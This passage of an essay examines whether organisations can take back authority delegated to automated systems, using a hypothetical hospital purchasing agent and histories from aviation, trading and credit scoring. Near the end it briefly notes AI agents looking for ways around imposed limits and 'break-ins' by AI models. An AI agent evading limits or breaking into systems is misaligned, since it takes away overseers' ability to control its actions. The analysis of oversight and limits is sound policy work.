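The Pentagon's experience suggests that organisations can change AI suppliers, which counts against one version of some critics' claim that they will be unable to take back what they delegate to AI. Whether they can replace AI with people is harder to judge. Zhou's own clinic tried an AI system for colonoscopies for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. The Norwegian doctors also carried on without theirs. In both cases, doctors were still doing the work with the AI's help, and the experienced ones had gained little from it. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could return to human staff because they could still find people who knew the job. None of these organisations had let AI do most of its work for years and then returned to people alone.

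The main objection requires only that withdrawing authority be expensive, not that it be impossible, which the evidence doesn't show. Suppose the purchasing agent's faults cost the hospital 30,000 dollars a month. If switching to another vendor's agent costs 100,000 dollars and removes the faults, the hospital recovers the money in just over three months. Returning to clerks, with four in reserve and five new ones a month, costs 965,000 dollars in missed orders alone. Recovering that would take 32 months even if the clerks' wages were no higher than the agent's fees, so the hospital might reasonably put up with the faults rather than return to clerks.

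Being able to change supplier limits the power of any one AI company. It protects the hospital much less if all the available models share a fault, or if the hospital is worried that it has handed too much to AI of any kind. After the change, a different system would make the hospital's decisions, but the hospital would still have nobody who could make them without AI.

### A drill for withdrawal

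The hospital can find out how well it would cope by running without the agent for a set period. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how people perform with it and without it. For the purchasing agent, a drill could work as follows:

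1. Choose five working days and a set of orders that includes the critical items. Four clerks have about 150 hours in a week, enough for 450 orders at 20 minutes each.
2. Remove the agent's permission to place those orders. Let it keep preparing them where the clerks cannot see them, so that a manager can compare the two lists each evening.
3. Stop the drill if a critical item falls below three days' supply.
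4. Record the time each order takes, the errors, the items nobody ordered, and every password, phone number or price the clerks could not find.
5. On another occasion, give the same orders to a different vendor's agent, which tests dependence on the supplier.

The clerks' wages for the week come to 4,500 dollars. The results might look like this:

| What the hospital measures | Expected | Result | What to do about it |
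|---|---|---|---|
| Orders placed | 450 | 300 | Plan for 1,200 orders a month, or 12 percent, until the clerks get faster |
| Orders with errors | 2% | 5% | Give the clerks a fixed share of orders every week |
| Critical items nobody ordered | 0 | 4 | Keep a printed list with minimum stocks |
| Suppliers the clerks could not reach | 0 | 6 of 40 | Record a named contact for each supplier |

Heydari points out that taking the AI away reveals what people can do now, after using it, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Present ability is the right thing to measure when deciding whether the hospital could withdraw. However, an announced drill will make the hospital look better prepared than it is, because staff will look up passwords the week before. Five days is also too short to reveal problems that build up slowly, such as a supply contract that expires because only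 the agent was tracking the date. After a few announced drills, Ruiz should hold one without warning the clerks, preferably in a week when one of them is on holiday.

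## What happened in aviation, finance and credit

According to the main objection, people will keep handing authority to useful machines and seldom take any back. AI agents are too new to show whether this happens over decades, but pilots have used automatic controls since before the First World War, and lenders and traders have relied on formulas and computers for at least forty years.

Authority can grow through more decisions or through more discretion, which is the range of choices an agent can make without anyone's approval. The hospital's purchasing agent makes more decisions if it places 20,000 orders a month instead of 10,000 under the same mandate. It gains discretion if the hospital lets it choose new suppliers, even if it places no more orders.

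### Autopilots and flight computers

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in 1914. It used gyroscopes to keep the plane level and had almost no discretion. With later versions, the pilot chose a course and height for the machine to hold and could switch it off at any time. Airlines wanted autopilots because steering for hours is tiring. The case for automatic landing was that pilots can't see a runway in fog. A British airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965.

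The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, gave computers the power to overrule the pilot. The computers prevent the plane from banking more than 67 degrees, for example, or raising its nose until the wings stall. A frightened pilot can therefore pull the controls all the way back without losing the aircraft. On Boeing's 777, pilots can override similar limits by using more force on the controls. The two manufacturers had much the same technology, so its capability did not determine how much authority they gave it.

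Computers that can overrule pilots may do so because of faulty data. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus corrected the software but kept the limits on what pilots could do. Eight months later an Air France A330 had the opposite problem when ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off and the stall protection stopped working. The crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

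Automation has also removed people from the cockpit. Long-distance airliners once needed a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The two pilots remain, although automatic systems can now fly most of a normal flight. A 2025 study for the European regulator EASA concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot at the controls for long stretches was as safe as flying with two. Dropping the second pilot would save airlines a lot of money, but regulators have so far resisted that pressure.

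### Überlingen and the order to obey the machine

After a collision over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986, the US Congress required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two planes come too close, their TCAS units issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. Air traffic controllers also keep planes apart, and for years the rules were unclear about which instructions a pilot should follow if the controller's conflicted with TCAS's.

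On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger plane and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later the planes' onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction, although the copilot twice questioned the descent, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

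The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but he missed the message because another crew was calling him. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual warning on his screen. The main telephone lines were down for the same reason, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

The Tupolev's operating manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had told pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow TCAS, because controllers might not know what TCAS was advising. FlightGlobal published a contrary reading, that ICAO's own operating rules put the controller first. The BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in 2001, when two Japanese airliners came within about 10 metres of each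 other after one pilot followed TCAS and the other did not, according to FlightGlobal.

Mixing obedience to TCAS with independent judgement is especially dangerous because its two instructions work only as a pair. Suppose each crew independently follows TCAS 90 percent of the time and otherwise does the reverse. Both crews follow it in 81 percent of conflicts, but in 18 percent only one does, so the planes both climb or both descend. If each crew follows it 99 percent of the time, that share falls to about 2 percent. Telling pilots to use their judgement would have been poor advice, even if their judgement was usually good.

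In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS whatever the controller says. In March 2003 ICAO's council adopted a requirement for airlines' manuals to cover the use of collision-avoidance systems (ICAO, 2003). By 2007 pilots had to follow TCAS "even if there is a conflict" with the controller, according to a bulletin from EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation. Since 2009 some Airbus autopilots have been able to fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves.

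This accident led regulators to give TCAS more authority and the human controller less. They had a strong case, because TCAS had information about both planes that the controller lacked. The authority they gave it was also very limited. It covers only whether and how fast a plane should climb or descend, usually for less than a minute, and a pilot may still refuse if following the instruction would endanger the aircraft.

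### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX handled differently from earlier 737s near a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. As first designed, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

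Hardly anyone outside Boeing understood how much authority MCAS had gained. About three hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. An official who did not know about the change agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and its staff had noted in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might require more certification and training.

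MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise the nose. The crash killed 189 people. A similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed 157 more in March 2019. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX since 2020 |
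|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two |
| Activations | One each time | Repeated | One for each time the angle becomes too high |
| Strength | Limited, so that pilots could counteract it | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Stops while pilots still have enough control |
| What pilots had to do if it went wrong | Pull back on the stick | Carry out an emergency procedure | Use basic flying skills |

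The 2.5-degree limit applied separately to each activation, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots released their trim switch. The hospital's mandate includes daily and monthly spending caps to guard against the same kind of repetition.

The FAA had also delegated much of its checking. Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf were responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and for 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA at first kept the approval of safety analyses relevant to MCAS, but later delegated that too. Boeing answered that it had told regulators about the wider range of MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. Both accounts could be true, because the committee found that the information went to separate groups and nobody at the FAA put it together.

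The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again 20 months later, after a review that took over 60,000 hours (FAA 2020). The plane kept MCAS, but with tighter limits on what the system could do. The agency also took back from Boeing the right to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In 2025, after several years of closer supervision, it began to return part of that right.

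### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland has far more discretion than MCAS had, but only in an emergency. It can choose an airport, fly there, send radio messages to controllers, land and stop the engines. Garmin designed it for light aircraft whose only pilot has fallen ill, when the likely alternative is a crash. Garmin therefore had to show much less than it would have for a system meant to replace a healthy pilot.

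Garmin's Autoland system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). A twin-engine King Air landed safely near Denver with two pilots and no passengers on board. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks after losing cabin pressure, and that they decided to leave Autoland on. The plane's operator praised their judgement, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

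The pilots' decision to leave the system on was probably sensible, since low oxygen impairs thinking before people notice it. But the system was meant for incapacitated pilots, and in its first real use the pilots could have switched it off. If more pilots make the same choice, they will widen the system's role without any change to its software or certificate.

### Program trading and the crash of 1987

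Starting in the 1970s, stock exchanges let traders send orders by computer. This made it practical for an institution to buy or sell a large group of stocks at once, which is called *program trading*. One popular use in the 1980s was portfolio insurance, in which a fund used a formula to calculate how much stock to sell as prices fell.

Suppose a fund has 100 million dollars and must not fall below 80 million. Its rule is to hold stocks worth three times the gap between its value and that minimum, so it starts with 60 million in stocks and 40 million in cash. If stocks fall by 10 percent, the fund is worth 94 million and the gap shrinks to 14 million. The rule now allows 42 million in stocks, but the fund still holds 54 million, so it must sell 12 million. One fund can do this without trouble, but if many follow similar rules, their sales push prices down and they have to sell more.

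The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) blamed this process for much of the crash of October 1987. The Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large American companies, fell by 31 percent in four trading days and by 22.6 percent on 19 October alone. Bad news about trade and taxes started the decline, and "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds followed. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under 2 billion dollars of stock, plus futures contracts equivalent to another 2.8 billion. Each had assumed it could find buyers when it needed them, which the task force called an illusion of liquidity.

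The purchasing agent could create the same illusion. Suppose a glove supplier serves 100 hospitals and has enough spare stock for 10 of them to double their orders. An agent that doubles its order at the first sign of a shortage protects one hospital. If all 100 hospitals use agents that run on the same model and respond to the same news, their orders will cause the shortage. Every agent would be acting within its mandate, and no hospital could see the problem in its own records.

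Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, were less sure about the cause. The SEC's chairman reported that they found no single factor that explained the size of the crash (Ruder, 1988). Prices also collapsed in countries where program trading was rare. The formula probably made the fall faster and deeper, but it is hard to say by how much.

Many investors gave up portfolio insurance after the crash. This is one of the clearest cases of people withdrawing authority from an automatic rule. The task force also called for circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. In May 1988 a government working group proposed a halt if the Dow fell by 250 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*. The exchanges adopted that limit in October. People can halt trading without knowing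 which program is at fault or how it works, but a halt also stops human traders.

### The flash crash

Computers took over much of the ordinary work of trading during the next two decades. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for roughly half of American share trading by 2010. They were cheaper than human dealers and usually offered better prices, so investors had good reason to accept them. Their programs had wide discretion over what to trade, at what price and when to stop.

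On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. According to the regulators' joint investigation, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

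CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion. Many automatic traders stopped trading at once, leaving some shares with only the placeholder prices that dealers post when they don't want to trade, and a few sold for a penny. A five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered within the hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day, so the program was not the only cause.

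The recovery after the pause made regulators more confident in halts. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on limits for individual stocks. The first version stopped trading for five minutes if a stock moved 10 percent, according to a passage of the regulators' report reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). Exchanges later replaced it with price bands, which prevent trades outside a range around recent prices. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a preset financial limit before they reach the market.

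### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital was already subject to that rule when it lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete. It made that change in 2005 and didn't test the function again. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had bought or sold enough. This led to over 4 million trades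 in 154 stocks.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not marked as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The account's positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

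Knight's technicians then made matters worse. They thought the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Someone who takes over from a fast system without knowing what it is doing can do more harm than the system alone, so it matters that the hospital can close the purchasing account without first understanding the fault.

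Knight bore most of the loss itself. It came close to bankruptcy and paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with a competitor the year after the loss. Neither the risk of an expensive failure nor the legal duty to prevent it had been enough to make Knight connect one limit to one system.

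Sudden market moves have continued. The Congressional Research Service (2016) lists extreme swings in US government bonds in October 2014 and a drop of more than 1,000 points in the Dow in August 2015. During the 2015 drop, price limits triggered well over 1,000 trading halts in individual securities, and some investors could not tell what their funds were worth because shares the funds held had stopped trading. The exchanges later adjusted the limits. Market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, when the exchanges used them four times as the pandemic spread.

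The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved markets in normal conditions but that some kinds might worsen periods of market stress. Regulators have accepted this tradeoff, letting automatic trading grow while limiting the damage it can do in a few minutes.

### Credit scores

Before the 1950s an American who wanted a loan usually had to convince a loan officer, who judged character as well as income. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company to replace part of that judgement with a scorecard. Each fact about the applicant, such as years in the same job, was worth points based on how earlier borrowers had behaved. The lender chose the total an applicant needed to get the loan. Scorecards were cheaper and more consistent than loan officers, and lenders could check whether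 they worked.

The scorecard estimated risk and applied the cutoff, but a person still made the important choice of where to set it. Suppose a lender earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $9,400 on a default. It breaks even at a default risk of 600/(600 + 9,400), or 6 percent, and should refuse anyone with a higher risk.

Credit regulation came early, without a disaster to prompt it. In the 1970s campaigners showed that lenders were refusing loans to women and minorities who could repay them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants the right to specific reasons. Under the implementing rules, a lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders could keep using scorecards if they could say which facts had counted against the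 applicant.

Early scorecards belonged to individual lenders. In 1989 Fair and Isaac's company introduced a general score, based on credit bureau records, that any lender could buy. Landlords, insurers and telephone companies also began to use versions of it. The formula gained little discretion from this but a lot of power, because a low score could now lead many lenders and other businesses to refuse the same person. Previously, an applicant refused by one loan officer could try another bank, but now the next bank saw the same score.

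### Automated underwriting and the housing crash

In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most American home loans from lenders, each introduced software to assess mortgage applications. It cut the time for a decision from weeks to minutes. The software could recommend approval or refer the case to a human underwriter, so people still decided the doubtful cases. In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn reported that Freddie Mac's system predicted defaults better than human underwriters did and would have approved more minority applicants. Freddie Mac produced the study and had an interest in the result, but the result is consistent with the findings about judges, many of whom did worse than a simple risk tool.

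The sociologist Martha Poon has argued that lenders then stopped using scores mainly to screen people out and began using them to set prices, which made high-risk lending into a large business. The lender in the earlier example would refuse an applicant with a 15 percent risk of default at its usual terms. But if it can earn 1,659 dollars from each such borrower who repays, it breaks even, because its expected gain (0.85 × 1,659) is about equal to its expected loss (0.15 × 9,400). The score now determines what people pay as well as whether they get a loan, so it affects far more decisions.

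These calculations fail if the estimate of risk is wrong, or if many borrowers get into trouble at the same time. In the years before 2007, lenders made many loans without verifying applicants' incomes, and the models relied on data from a period of rising house prices. When prices fell across the United States, borrowers lost their homes and investors in the loans lost money. The federal government spent about $190 billion to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in business.

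The bad loans were mostly the fault of people who decided to stop verifying incomes, because a model cannot correct an invented salary. Automation did let lenders approve bad loans very quickly, and those that sold their loans within weeks had little reason to examine them closely.

The limits that followed applied mainly to what people entered into the system. A 2010 law required lenders to use verified income to establish that borrowers could repay. Fannie Mae raised the minimum credit score for loans assessed by its software to 620 in 2009. It removed that minimum in November 2025, long after house prices had recovered, and went back to relying on the software's assessment of the whole application.

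Many lenders now use machine-learned models, which find patterns in the data that no one specified in advance. Upstart, an American lending platform, reported at the end of 2024 that about 90 percent of its loans were fully automated. Such models tend to predict defaults somewhat better than older ones, but *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from a switch to machine learning.

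Lenders must still give reasons when they deny credit, and in 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that using a complex model does not exempt them. This only loosely limits which models they can use, because software can produce a list of plausible reasons for almost any score. In Europe, the SCHUFA ruling goes further by treating a credit score as itself a decision when the lender's decision depends heavily on it.

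### How the three compare

| | Aviation | Finance | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope granted | Narrow, and wide only in emergencies | Wide within a trading strategy | One loan at a time, later including its price |
| Speed | Seconds | Fractions of a second | Minutes to decide, years before losses appear |
| Reversibility | Pilots can switch most systems off, but a crash is final | Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades | A lender can reconsider a refusal, but a bad loan lasts for years |
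| Who bore the losses | Passengers and crews | The firm at fault, and other investors | Refused applicants, borrowers, investors and taxpayers |
| What triggered a limit | Fatal crashes | Sudden falls in the market | Campaigns against discrimination, then the housing crash |

Limits came fastest where a failure was public and its cause was traceable. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash. People who were refused loans rarely knew whether the lender had made a mistake, so protecting them took a political campaign. The hospital's patients would be in a similar position if the purchasing agent gradually chose worse supplies, because no single event would prompt an inquiry.

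The number of automated decisions grew in all three industries with few interruptions, but the authority given to machines grew in some cases and shrank in others. Instructions from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, gained priority over those from air traffic controllers, and lenders began to use credit scores to set prices. MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, gained authority in 2016 and lost most of that gain in 2020. Trading programs still choose what to buy, but now within price bands and financial limits that did not exist in 1987.

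A weaker version of the claim fits the record much better. Except in the case of portfolio insurance, people almost never took a whole task back from the machine. They limited what it could do and kept using it, often more than before. The 737 MAX carries passengers with MCAS on board, and automatic trading expanded after every new limit. The limits probably helped it expand, because investors and regulators will tolerate a system whose worst failure is smaller. Some limits also loosened once memory of the failure had faded, as with Boeing's certificates and Fannie Mae's minimum score.

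Nearly all the cuts to these systems' power came after the damage. The two exceptions are the duty to explain credit refusals, which came before lenders depended on general scores, and the requirement for a second pilot, which regulators have kept without waiting for a crash. Civil rights campaigners in credit and pilots' unions in aviation were organised, had a reason to press for these limits, and could see what they would lose without them.

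### From certified systems to general-purpose AI

These histories are useful mainly because the people in them faced familiar pressures. Boeing wanted to avoid training costs, Knight was hurrying to be ready for a new trading program, and mortgage lenders were paid by volume. These pressures didn't depend on how the technology worked, and a hospital that buys an AI agent will face similar ones. The histories also support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that external limits can work, since a trading halt stops a sophisticated program as reliably as a simple one.

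But engineers could define what these systems had to do. TCAS can give only a short list of instructions, and its designers could simulate millions of encounters before anyone relied on it. An AI agent with email and a web browser isn't limited to a short list of actions. Review also takes time. The FAA's 60,000 hours equal about 30 years of one person's full-time work, spent largely on one function of one aircraft, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. A regulator that applied the same standard to AI would still be reviewing one model after customers had moved on to the next.

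The older systems also never looked for a way around a limit. Boeing's cap on MCAS held because MCAS had no other way to move the tail. A cap on an AI agent needs to hold even if the agent looks for other ways to finish its task, as OpenAI's agent did. Aviation and finance have little experience with limiting systems that do this.

People who can replace a general-purpose system may also be harder to find. Automation left pilots, controllers, traders and inspectors with work that machines could not do, and these people noticed the failures and demanded changes. A general-purpose system could take over the inspector's job along with the pilot's. We cannot learn from these histories how well limits survive when the people who would impose them rely on the same kind of system.

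A general-purpose agent might be safer in one respect. Knight's old function could not detect that 4 million trades were too many for 212 orders, and MCAS could not detect that two experienced pilots were counteracting it. A current AI model would probably recognise that both situations were abnormal and might stop to ask. That would help, but after the break-ins by Anthropic's models, nobody should rely on it instead of limiting what the agent can do.

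Few other fields record failures as thoroughly as aviation, which has crash investigators and flight recorders, or finance, which keeps a record of every trade. The programs that choose what people see on social media have gained discretion for well over a decade, and regulators have taken little of it back, partly because people disagree about what harm the programs have done. Much of the work that people now give to AI, such as writing, advice and research, has more in common with those programs than with an autopilot. People would probably take longer to notice failures in such work and impose limits than they did in aviation and finance.
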